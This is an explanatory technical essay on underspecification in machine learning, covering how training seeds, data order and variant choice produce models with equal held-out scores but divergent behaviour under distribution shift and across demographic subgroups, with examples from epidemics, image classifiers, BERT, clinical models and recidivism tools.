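To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues retrain a model several times, changing only the seed or another minor detail, and confirm that the held-out scores are nearly equal. They then run stress tests on the models, which may use subgroups, altered or newly collected data, or pairs of inputs that should get the same answer. They check how much the stress-test results vary, whether held-out scores predict those results, and whether the variation exceeds what chance would produce. A few seeds cover only a small part of $\mathcal F^*$, so a pipeline can be underspecified even if every run passes the stress tests.

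### An epidemic with two possible peaks

Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. It divides a population of $N$ people into $S$ who can still catch the disease, $I$ who are infected and $R$ who have recovered:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S-\frac{I}{D},\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\frac{I}{D}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious (not the disagreement between two models, as earlier). At first almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately.

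Suppose one person in a population of a million is infected on day 0, and two training runs end with different parameters:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate $\beta$ | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Infectious period $D$ | 5 days | 10 days |
| Early growth rate $\beta-1/D$ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| People infected on day 20 | about 400 | about 400 |
| Share still susceptible at the peak | 40% | 25% |
| Share infected at the peak | 23% | 40% |

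Infections stop growing when new infections balance recoveries, which happens when $S/N$ has fallen to $1/(\beta D)$. Solving the equations up to that point gives a peak share of

$$1-\frac{1+\ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}.$$

Runs 1 and 2 fit the first 20 days equally well, but a health service that used run 2 would prepare for almost twice as many patients at once as one that used run 1. The curves separate only after a sizeable share of the population has caught the disease, and by then the forecast is much less useful.

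D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from exactly these equations, so the model was correct. They still found parameter settings that fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The starting value of $D$ determined which setting gradient descent reached. Epidemiologists deal with this ambiguity by using other evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

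### How far disagreement can grow

There is a limit on the disagreement if the new data overlap with the training data. Let $P$ be the distribution of training inputs and $Q$ the distribution in use, and suppose no input is more than $B$ times as common under $Q$ as under $P$. Every squared difference between two predictions then counts at most $B$ times as much as before, so

$$\mathbb E_Q\big[(f_1(x)-f_2(x))^2\big]\;\le\; B\;\mathbb E_P\big[(f_1(x)-f_2(x))^2\big].$$

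The same holds for the share of inputs that two classifiers label differently. If both models have an excess squared loss of $\Delta$ on the training distribution, the right side is at most $4B\Delta$.

For example, suppose each model has an excess loss of 0.001. Their mean squared difference on patients like those in training is then at most 0.004, which allows a typical gap of about 6 percentage points. If a clinic uses the models only for a group that made up 2% of the training patients, that group is 50 times as common as before, so the bound rises to 0.2, which allows a typical gap of about 45 points. The models reach this bound if their mean squared difference in training was the full 0.004 and they agree on everyone outside the group.

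Labels don't appear in the inequality, so it holds even if the same test results indicate a different disease at the new clinic. In that case, both models may be wrong while still agreeing.

If the new data contain inputs that never occurred in training, $B$ is infinite and there is no bound. The early epidemic data, for example, include nothing from the late phase, when many people are immune. D'Amour and colleagues describe underspecification as a lack of positivity, the statistical term for this missing overlap. Developers can rarely calculate $B$ for images or text, so the inequality is mainly useful for understanding why overlap matters and where models are likely to disagree. Fehlauer and colleagues found that language models with different seeds disagree most on rare words, which may be common in a specialised field.

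### Random features and genetic risk scores

D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a network that is simple enough for exact calculations. It has one hidden layer, whose weights $W$ are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights $\theta$:

$$f_W(x)=\theta^{\mathsf T}\sigma(Wx).$$

When the network has more hidden units than training examples, many choices of $\theta$ fit the data perfectly, and training picks the smallest. In very large networks with enough data, any two random draws of $W$ lead to practically the same mean squared error, $R$. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the errors of the two models on one input, then

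$$\mathbb E\,[(f_1-f_2)^2]=2R-2\,\mathbb E\,[h_1h_2].$$

Over a wide range of network sizes, the disagreement between two models was not far from $2R$, so their errors were almost uncorrelated. By the midpoint identity, averaging two such models would roughly halve the loss. The correct answers contain no noise here, so $R$ is also the excess loss, and the disagreement is about half of its maximum, $4R$.

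A shift in the data can therefore harm only one of the models. D'Amour and colleagues added the same small vector to every test input, choosing it based on one model's weights. That model's error roughly tripled, while the error of an independently drawn model hardly changed. Ordinary changes in data are not tailored to a particular model, so this result shows how vulnerable a model can be rather than how it will usually perform.

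Genetic risk scores, which predict a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants, provide an example with real data. Neighbouring variants tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which of them affects the trait, so researchers sort them into clusters and use one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues used 129 clusters to predict pressure inside the eye. They trained 1,000 models on 82,309 people of British ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. One model used the variants that a standard program selects, and the other 999 used one variant drawn at random from each cluster.

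All 1,000 models performed similarly on other British people. Their performance varied much more on 14,898 people whom the study classed as non-British, and the rank correlation between the models' performance in the two groups was only 0.135. (A rank correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order in both groups, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.) The standard program's selection was slightly better than the random ones for British people but had no advantage in the other group. A variant that doesn't affect the trait but often occurs with one that does can predict well in one population and badly in another where the two occur together less often.

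Retraining with a new seed would not have revealed this problem. Each model is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Such a model has a single best solution, so a second run with the same variants would return the same parameters. The arbitrary step was choosing the variants, which happened before training.

### Fifty runs of an image classifier

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard deep network for image classification, 50 times on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, 30 times from the same starting weights. They tested both on artificially distorted ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

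| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Independent errors on individual images could explain the variation between runs on ordinary ImageNet pictures, much as Jordan later found for CIFAR-10. On pixelated images, the accuracy of ResNet-50 runs had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.22 points on a test of 50,000 images, so some runs really are better than others at recognising pixelated objects.

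A run's accuracy on ordinary images did not clearly predict how well it would do on the distorted ones. Pretraining on a huge collection of images made BiT far more accurate under distortion, but it didn't always make its runs more consistent. They varied less than the ResNet-50 runs on pixelated images but more on low-contrast images.

ObjectNet gave a different result. Accuracy barely varied between runs, but individual predictions did:

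| | Error, ImageNet | Disagreement, ImageNet | Error, ObjectNet | Disagreement, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.1% | 16.0% | 74.1% | 50.9% |
| BiT | 13.8% | 6.4% | 48.0% | 25.3% |

Two ResNet-50 runs gave different labels to half of the ObjectNet photographs, even though their accuracies typically differed by less than one percentage point. Most of the rise in disagreement accompanied the rise in errors. Disagreement was about two thirds of the error rate on both collections for ResNet-50, and about half for BiT. Pixelation, unlike the new photographs, also widened the accuracy gap between runs.

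### Medical models in new conditions

A shift can be as ordinary as a new camera. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a network ten times to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. The runs ranked patients by risk about equally well on the standard test set but varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. There were only 287 of these images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test indicated that the smaller number did not explain the difference. Two of the runs also assigned similarly accurate probabilities on all four familiar camera types and clearly different ones on the new type. (A classifier of skin conditions gave weaker signs of a similar problem across skin types.)

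Hospital records raise a subtler problem, because they reflect how a hospital works as well as how ill its patients are. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose the condition with a blood test for creatinine. Most patients have this test routinely at night or in the morning, while those who need closer monitoring also have it later in the day. As a result, about 6% of patients tested between midnight and 6 a.m. had the condition, compared with 9% between 6 p.m. and midnight, although it was about equally common at all hours. A model can use the hour of the test as a clue, but that clue will be misleading in a hospital with a different routine.

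The researchers tested how much the models relied on such clues by changing the recorded times in the test data and removing the results of less relevant blood tests. They compared 15 models, with five seeds for each of three network types. All of them performed somewhat worse on the altered data, and the differences between them grew. Among five models of the same type that differed only in seed, the gap between the best and worst scores for any part of the day rose from 0.2–0.3 points to 0.4–0.5 points.

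The average score changed only slightly, but many individual predictions changed. In one comparison, moving early-morning records to the evening and removing the extra blood tests cancelled 1,700 warnings from one run and 1,663 from another. Only 646 of the cancelled warnings were the same, a difference that a hospital would miss if it looked only at the totals.

The researchers also trained a model without the time of day as an input. It scored 36.8 on the standard test, slightly above the other models' range of 34.6 to 36.6. Good predictions therefore do not require the time of day, which suggests underspecification rather than a structural conflict. But leaving the time out of a model's inputs does not guarantee that its predictions are independent of it. The researchers could still infer the time of day from the new model's internal values with 85% accuracy, because other entries in the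 records carry the same information.

### Language models that learn different shortcuts

The widest variation appeared in a language task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final layer. On ordinary test sentences, their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

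McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. This often works, but "the lawyer visited the doctor" does not follow from "the doctor visited the lawyer". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best run had only partly learned to use word order. The worst runs consistently answered wrongly because they relied on the shortcut.

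Later analysis suggests that these runs learned two different strategies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the runs that did relatively well on such sentences lie in a different valley of the loss landscape from the runs that failed. Measuring the loss at points between two sets of weights could therefore reveal a difference that does not show up in ordinary accuracy.

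D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger version of BERT. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times. Ordinary accuracy again stayed within about a point, while accuracy on the shortcut tests varied widely, and both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed had an effect. The rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on McCoy and colleagues' sentences was 0.07. The correlation with ordinary accuracy reached about 0.4 only for sentences with spelling mistakes. Results on different stress tests were also mostly unrelated, so a developer who picks the best run on one test has little reason to expect it to do well on the others.

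### When accuracy carries over

These experiments compare models that are almost equal on familiar data. When models differ widely in quality, their accuracy on familiar data often predicts their accuracy on shifted data very well. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to deep networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line.

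The line becomes straight after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with the matching point on a normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, the line accounted for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a new set of test images collected in the same way as CIFAR-10. It accounted for 99.6% on a similar remake of ImageNet and 98.4% on satellite images from later years.

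Even a line that fits this closely leaves room for differences between seeds. If it accounts for 99.5% of the variation, models typically deviate from it by about 7% of the spread among all the models. With a spread of 10 percentage points, that is roughly 0.7 points, several times the variation in ordinary accuracy between seeds. A language model's loss has the same limitation when used to predict its test scores.

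Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple theory. Suppose there are two equally common classes, with labels $y=1$ and $y=-1$. The inputs of each class are spread evenly in all directions around a centre, $y\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^{\mathsf T}\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution that the probit transform reverses. Now let the shift rescale the centre by $\alpha$, move it by $\beta$ in a random direction $v$ of length 1, and multiply the spread by $\gamma$. The rescaled accuracy becomes

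$$\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\mathsf T}\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\;+\;\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\mathsf T}v}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The first term is the old rescaled accuracy times a constant, which gives a straight line. The second term varies between models, but it is tiny when the inputs have many dimensions, because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to any given $\theta$.

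The argument assumes that the shift's direction is unrelated to the models. D'Amour and colleagues' random-feature example violates this assumption because they choose the shift based on one model's weights, so the two theories are compatible. A shift in a random direction harms equally accurate models about equally, but a shift along a direction in which they differ does not. A change in hospital routine can be the second kind of shift if models from some training runs rely on the routine and others don't.

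Accuracy that stays on the line does not make individual predictions reproducible. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that when accuracy follows a line, the agreement between pairs of neural networks follows nearly the same one. From the lines they fitted for CIFAR-10.1, one can calculate what happens to a typical model and a typical pair:

| | On CIFAR-10 | On CIFAR-10.1 |
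|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one model | 95% | 88% |
| Agreement between two models | 95% | 89% |

Disagreement more than doubles in this example, from 5% to 11%, even though the shift is mild and accuracy behaves predictably.

The pattern is also useful, because measuring agreement requires no labels. A developer can run several networks on unlabelled new data, fit the line for agreement and use it to estimate accuracy. Where the pattern held, the estimates were off by at most 2 percentage points on average. Unlike the method of Jiang and colleagues, this one does not assume that the runs are calibrated, and it works for networks with different architectures. Baek and colleagues found the matching lines only for neural networks, and they don't know why the lines match.

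### Where the line breaks

The clearest exception is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting breast cancer that has spread. The new test images come from a hospital that contributed no training data, and hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The variation remained when they averaged ten runs of each type of model, so the random seed is not its only cause. Stronger alterations to the training images reduced the variation but did not remove it.

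Some artificial distortions also break the pattern. When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as real images, the line accounted for 93%. This difference fits their theory, which predicts that the line should hold when the shift preserves the shape of the data's spread but can fail otherwise.

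For Camelyon17, Baek and colleagues found that agreement between networks also departed from a line, as it did for wildlife photographs from new camera locations. Developers can check for this warning sign without labels. If agreement does not follow a line, accuracy on ordinary test data is probably a poor guide to accuracy on the new data.

Better ordinary accuracy can even go with worse accuracy on new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, relate the shape of the plot to its likely cause:

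| Accuracy on new data, plotted against ordinary accuracy | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Rising line | mild shift |
| Vertical line | underspecification |
| Low, flat line | shift too severe for any of the models |
| Falling line | structural conflict |

Teney and colleagues took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Accuracy at the new hospital depended strongly on the network's original seed. Within most networks, though, longer retraining slightly raised ordinary accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. Plotting all ten networks together after the same amount of retraining hid this trend, because the points formed a vertical line. They think this is partly why earlier studies missed cases where one accuracy falls as the other rises.

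They found similar trends, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. But on Camelyon17 the differences in ordinary accuracy were very small, and the trend was obvious only after they added models trained specifically to differ from one another. Their results show that such trade-offs occur in real data, but not that they are common in ordinary training. They are also evidence against assuming that a developer can always improve behaviour on new data without lowering the held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues expect this to be possible when underspecification is the main obstacle.

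Teney and colleagues also cite Mania and Sra's explanation of the rising line. It requires inputs to have similar probabilities in both datasets, which is close to saying that $B$ is small. It also requires that a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. Runs with equal accuracy but different errors don't meet the second condition, which is another reason the line is less informative about seeds.

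### Newer models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show the same problem in current types of model. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition system built on a 2-billion-parameter language model, using 460 hours of audiobooks. Six runs started from identical weights and differed only in their random seed. Their word error rates (roughly, the percentage of words transcribed wrongly) differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers.

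The run with the lowest error rate on the audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice. Its lead on the audiobooks was probably luck, since the runs differed there by only 0.04 points, but a developer who followed the usual practice of deploying the best-scoring run would have chosen the worst one for Common Voice. The problem was smaller in a version with 8 billion parameters, where three runs differed by 0.06 points on the audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

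More training data didn't always reduce the effect of the random seed. Ginjala and colleagues measured how much the seed changed the differences in error rate between groups of speakers. On their main measure, the seed's effect grew when they went from 100 to 460 hours of clear recordings. At 960 hours, with harder recordings added, its effect was smaller on most measures. They could not establish whether the amount of data or its variety caused this decrease.

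Choosing the seed that does best on one test set may not help on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies image classifiers for which a program can prove that small changes to an input will not alter the label. The share of images with such a proof varied greatly from seed to seed. For handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second, but for images of frost on Mars, the correlation between seeds' results on the two test sets was as low as 0.31. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that when results vary between seeds, more evidence is needed to claim that one model beats another.

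Results on some targeted tests vary less between seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained language models with three seeds and tested whether they preferred grammatical to ungrammatical sentences across 3,264 combinations of grammatical pattern and training setup. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, and in nine out of ten cases it was at most 0.16. However, the score shrinks differences in accuracy at or below chance. A gap between 30% and 50% accuracy counts as 0.07, while one between 80% and 100% counts as 0.4. Seeds that fail a test to very different degrees can therefore look consistent, and McCoy and colleagues found much of their variation at or below chance.

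## Can two models with equal loss treat subgroups differently?

Two models with the same average loss can treat a small group very differently, because a slight improvement for everyone else can offset much worse results for the group. This matters to a developer who needs good accuracy for both women and men, and Ahn and colleagues give it as one reason to look beyond the loss. In experiments, the random seed alone can change how closely a model follows gender stereotypes. But groups in test data are often small, so part of the measured variation between runs is sampling noise.

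### What a single average leaves open

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population:

| | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, group | Accuracy, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model B | 94.4% | 50% | 90% |

For a group with a share $\pi$ of the population, the average loss is

$$L=\pi L_{\text{group}}+(1-\pi)L_{\text{rest}}.$$

Fixing the overall loss $L$ gives one equation with two unknowns, the group's loss and the loss for everyone else. If the group's loss rises, the loss for everyone else only has to fall by $\pi/(1-\pi)$ times as much to keep $L$ the same, where $\pi$ is the group's share of the data. For a group of 10%, that is one ninth as much. Each additional group adds another unknown loss, but there is still only one equation.

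Similar predictions protect a group better than similar losses do. The mean squared difference between two models' predictions, $D$, is also a weighted average over the group and the rest, and neither part can be negative. Therefore

$$D_{\text{group}}\le \frac{D}{\pi}.$$

This is the earlier bound for shifted data, applied to a population consisting only of the group. If $D$ is 0.004, as in the earlier example, the limit for a group that makes up 10% of the population is 0.04, which allows a typical gap of 20 percentage points.

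The bound also limits how much two classifiers can differ in accuracy, because the difference cannot exceed the share of people they label differently. If two runs disagree on 1% of everyone, their accuracy on a group that makes up 10% of the population can differ by at most 10 points. Models A and B must disagree on at least 40% of the group and 4.4% of the majority, or 8% of everyone. A developer would notice this by comparing their predictions, but not by comparing only their overall accuracy.

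Fairness measures can also conflict. Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of each group, whereas equalised odds requires equal error rates. In the Catalan prison data that Singh and Castillo used, 50% of people under 30 reoffended after release, compared with 36% of older people. A perfect predictor would satisfy equalised odds but not demographic parity, because it would flag 50% of the younger group and 36% of the older group.

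### Skin types and gender stereotypes

By chance alone, accuracy varies more between runs in a small group than in a large one. D'Amour and colleagues tried to separate this noise from real differences in a classifier of skin conditions. They fine-tuned it ten times with different random starting weights in the fine-tuned layers and compared accuracy by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Accuracy varied more between runs within some skin types than on the whole test set. They then repeatedly shuffled the skin types among the test images and measured the variation in these random groups. The p-value for a skin type is roughly the share of shuffles in which the random group varied at least as much as the real one.

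| Skin type | Test images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only the variation for type IV looked systematic, and the evidence for it is weak, because four independent tests have about an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower. D'Amour and colleagues call the results exploratory. Type V could still differ despite its high p-value, since 109 images are too few to detect any but a very large difference.

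Their experiments with BERT gave clearer results. They again fine-tuned their five pretrained versions 20 times each, this time to score how similar two sentences are. All 100 models performed about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and human judgements.

To test for stereotypes, the researchers compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". A model that does not associate doctors with either gender should give both pairs the same similarity score. For each profession, they calculated how much closer the model placed its sentence to the "woman" sentence than to the "man" sentence. They then correlated these differences with the percentage of women in each profession, using US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

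On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier study found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of system, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the system. The rank correlation between accuracy and stereotyping was only 0.21 on the first task and 0.08 on the second, so a model can be accurate without relying heavily on stereotypes.

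These correlations measure how closely a model's associations follow the employment figures, so a model whose associations differ only slightly between "man" and "woman" could still have a high correlation.

The pretraining seed also affected scores on StereoSet, a benchmark that rewards models for choosing sensible sentences without favouring stereotypes. The five pretrained versions differed by up to 3.35 points. The top six models in the benchmark's public ranking in October 2020 differed by less than that, although they varied in size, design and training data.

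### Seeds, software and data order

Fixing the seed does not make fairness results reproducible. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues tested 27 ways of training image classifiers, 22 of which were meant to reduce bias. They trained 16 models each way with the same seed, starting weights and data order, so the models differed only because of rounding and parallel computation.

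In the most variable case, a classifier of face photographs, the gap between women's and men's positive prediction rates ranged from 27.3 to 39.9 percentage points. In some other cases, the gap varied by less than 0.1 points. Another measure is 0% when both groups receive positive predictions equally often and 100% when one group receives none. With one method, this measure was 17.9% in one run and 20.4% in another. A US legal case used 20% as the limit, so only the first model would have passed.

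The variation can also make a method for reducing bias look better than it is. One method had an average bias score of 8.7% over 16 runs, worse than the 7.4% for ordinary training. But a single run of each could have given 6.1% for the method and 7.8% for ordinary training. Such a reversal was possible in 14 of 154 comparisons. Qian and colleagues also found that only about a third of 32 papers on fairness in deep learning used more than one training run.

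Correcting one measure of bias often made another worse. Of the 22 methods for reducing bias, 15 increased at least one of seven measures. Qian (2022), in a poster also titled *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, reports that in 53 of the 154 comparisons, fairness varied more between runs than it did with ordinary training.

Data order seems to matter much more than starting weights for differences between groups. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on American census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000. After each pass through the data, they averaged two gaps between women and men, one in how often the model correctly identified high earners and the other in how often it mistook low earners for high earners. This average gap rose and fell almost in step across 50 runs with the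 same data order and different starting weights, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.04 across 50 runs with the same starting weights and different data orders.

Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, found that every source of randomness had about the same effect. They counted changes in individual predictions, whereas Ganesh and colleagues measured a gap between group averages. Runs with different starting weights can have the same gap even if they make mistakes about different people.

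The gap depended mostly on the latest training examples. Ganesh and colleagues trained 1,000 saved models with different histories on the same sequence of examples, and the models' gaps became similar within one pass through the data. High-earning women were the smallest group in the data, and the share of them whose prediction changed at least once late in training was almost twice as high as in any other group.

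A developer can therefore influence the gap without changing the data. Ganesh and colleagues trained finished models for one more pass through the data, ordering the examples so that the last batches contained equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. This reduced the gap about as much as established methods for reducing bias. A less balanced order made the gap wider than in ordinary training but preserved overall performance, so someone could also use data order to introduce bias that the average score would not reveal.

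### How much of the measured unfairness is noise?

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that much of the unfairness reported on standard datasets disappeared when they averaged over many models. They trained 101 models at a time, each on a random resample of the training data, and repeated this for ten splits of the data into training and test sets.

They also measured self-consistency, the probability that two of the models make the same prediction for a person. It is 1 if all models agree and about 0.5 if they are evenly split. For one type of model on COMPAS data, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means the models split roughly 82 to 18 or more evenly. Nearly a quarter of the people had a self-consistency close to 0.5. Resampling changes the training data as well as the random draws, so runs that differ only in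 their seed would probably disagree less than these figures suggest.

Despite this disagreement about individuals, the average gap between groups was small. For another type of model on COMPAS data, the false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders whom the model flagged) averaged 14.7% for non-white people and 12.6% for white people. Earlier studies often reported much larger gaps, but many relied on a handful of models. Individual models in these experiments had very different error rates for the two groups.

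Many fairness datasets have fewer than 25,000 examples, which makes measured gaps between groups unreliable. Suppose a model's true false positive rate is 14% for two groups, and each group has 500 people who did not reoffend. The measured gap would then have a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points from the choice of test cases alone, which is about the size of the average gap on COMPAS.

In an older income dataset, the models missed 11.6% of the positive cases among men and 5.3% among women. This difference remained when Cooper and colleagues averaged over many models, so noise does not explain it. Larger datasets do not always reveal larger gaps. In 244,107 mortgage records from New York, the average difference in missed cases between Hispanic or Latino applicants and others was only 0.7 percentage points.

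A small average gap across models also may not protect people subject to one particular model. If half of the possible models disadvantage women and the other half disadvantage men by the same amount, the average gap is zero, but every model still disadvantages one group. Whether this happens depends on how much true error rates vary between models. Measuring that variation requires accounting for test noise, for example with Jordan's correction or the shuffling test of D'Amour and colleagues.

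### When fairness constraints make decisions more arbitrary

Models that treat groups equally can still make different decisions about the same person. Suppose ten models are each wrong about 10% of every group, but no two are wrong about the same person. Each model is then equally accurate for all groups, yet every person gets a wrong answer from exactly one model. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, prove that such sets of models are possible for any data if nothing restricts the kind of model.

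They also show that a fairness constraint can replace a single most accurate model with two equally accurate ones. In their example, a model accepts everyone above a threshold on a line. The most accurate threshold is 0, but its average gap in error rates between two groups is 0.15, and the constraint allows at most 0.1. Moving the threshold far enough in either direction shrinks the gap. This leaves two equally accurate thresholds, one on each side of 0, which give opposite decisions for people between them.

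Long and colleagues tested this on real data from Brazil's college entrance exam. They trained ten models with different seeds to predict whether a student had a high or low humanities score, then applied three methods for reducing racial gaps in error rates. The average gap fell from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. With two of the methods, scores became more consistent across seeds for about half of the students but much less consistent for the other half. The third method produced models that agreed on 90% of students.

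Part of this increase may come from how they measured it. One of the two methods returns only a yes or no, while the original models return probabilities. If two models give 0.49 and 0.51, their scores differ by only 0.02, but rounding them to 0 and 1 raises the difference to 1, even though the decisions conflict either way. Comparing decisions before and after the correction would avoid this problem.

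Singh and Castillo suggest that fairness requirements may have had the opposite effect on their recidivism models, reducing conflict among them. Both effects are possible. When a developer discards unfair models from a fixed set, the share of people who receive conflicting predictions can only stay the same or fall. But Long and colleagues' corrected models were new and slightly less accurate, not selected from the original set. In the threshold example, neither fair threshold was among the most accurate before the constraint.

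### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If equally accurate models treat groups differently, a developer can choose one with smaller gaps between groups, with little or no loss of accuracy. This matters in American employment law. Even if an employer shows that its business needs a practice that disadvantages a protected group, a plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Black, Koepke and colleagues propose a duty to search for such alternatives, which would shift the task of finding them to companies.

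Singh and Castillo ran such a search for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. Among simple scoring rules that performed within 1% of the best one they had found, they looked for the smallest difference in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. For people released in 2019, the largest remaining difference was about 5 percentage points.

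This search produced the 78 rules whose predictions mostly agreed. Singh and Castillo propose resolving the remaining conflicts by giving each person the lowest risk score any of the rules assigns. The table compares this policy with the scoring rules they found before searching for fairer ones.

| People released in 2019 | Ordinary rules (average) | Lowest score from 78 fairer rules |
|---|---|---|
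| Accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Average of accuracy for reoffenders and others | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| False positive rate | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| False negative rate | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| Largest group gap, false positives | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Largest group gap, false negatives | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |

The gain in fairness on new cases was small. Ordinary rules had gaps of 30.1 and 15.7 points in the training data, but these mostly disappeared in the 2019 data even without the search. The remaining gaps are also hard to measure. Women made up less than 4% of all releases, which would mean about 70 of the 1,881 people in the test set. Perhaps 20 to 30 of them reoffended, so a single prediction could change their false negative rate by 3 to 5 points.

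The policy mainly reduces the number of people flagged, so it wrongly flags far fewer people who will not reoffend but misses almost twice as many who will. A single rule with a higher cut-off might have much the same effect. Singh and Castillo defend the policy on legal grounds. Spanish law requires a judgement of probability before release, and they apply the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. They also argue that under EU law a person who alleges discrimination must first produce evidence of it, which is difficult for prisoners who cannot see how the score works. The policy gives them the benefit of the doubt automatically. This reasoning applies to decisions that punish people, but a hospital that always chose the lowest estimate of a patient's risk could withhold treatment from those who need it.

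Choosing the fairest of many models can also favor a lucky one, as choosing the best seed did in Jordan's experiments. Gaps between small groups are noisier than overall accuracy, so the model with the smallest gap may rank first because of which people happen to be in the test data. A developer needs a separate set of people to check whether the gap stays small.

The same freedom of choice allows deception. In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, a study of nine credit datasets, Cavus (2026) warns that a lender could choose among legitimate training options to change the outcome for particular applicants without changing average performance. Inspecting the model's code or testing its answers would not reveal why the lender chose it, because the lender trained it normally. An auditor would need to know which other models the lender had considered.

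### Accuracy for specific persons under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes tools for assessing the risk of reoffending as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must document accuracy overall and for the "specific persons or groups of persons" on whom they intend the system to be used. A single average therefore does not satisfy the Act, although the Act does not define how to measure accuracy for one person.

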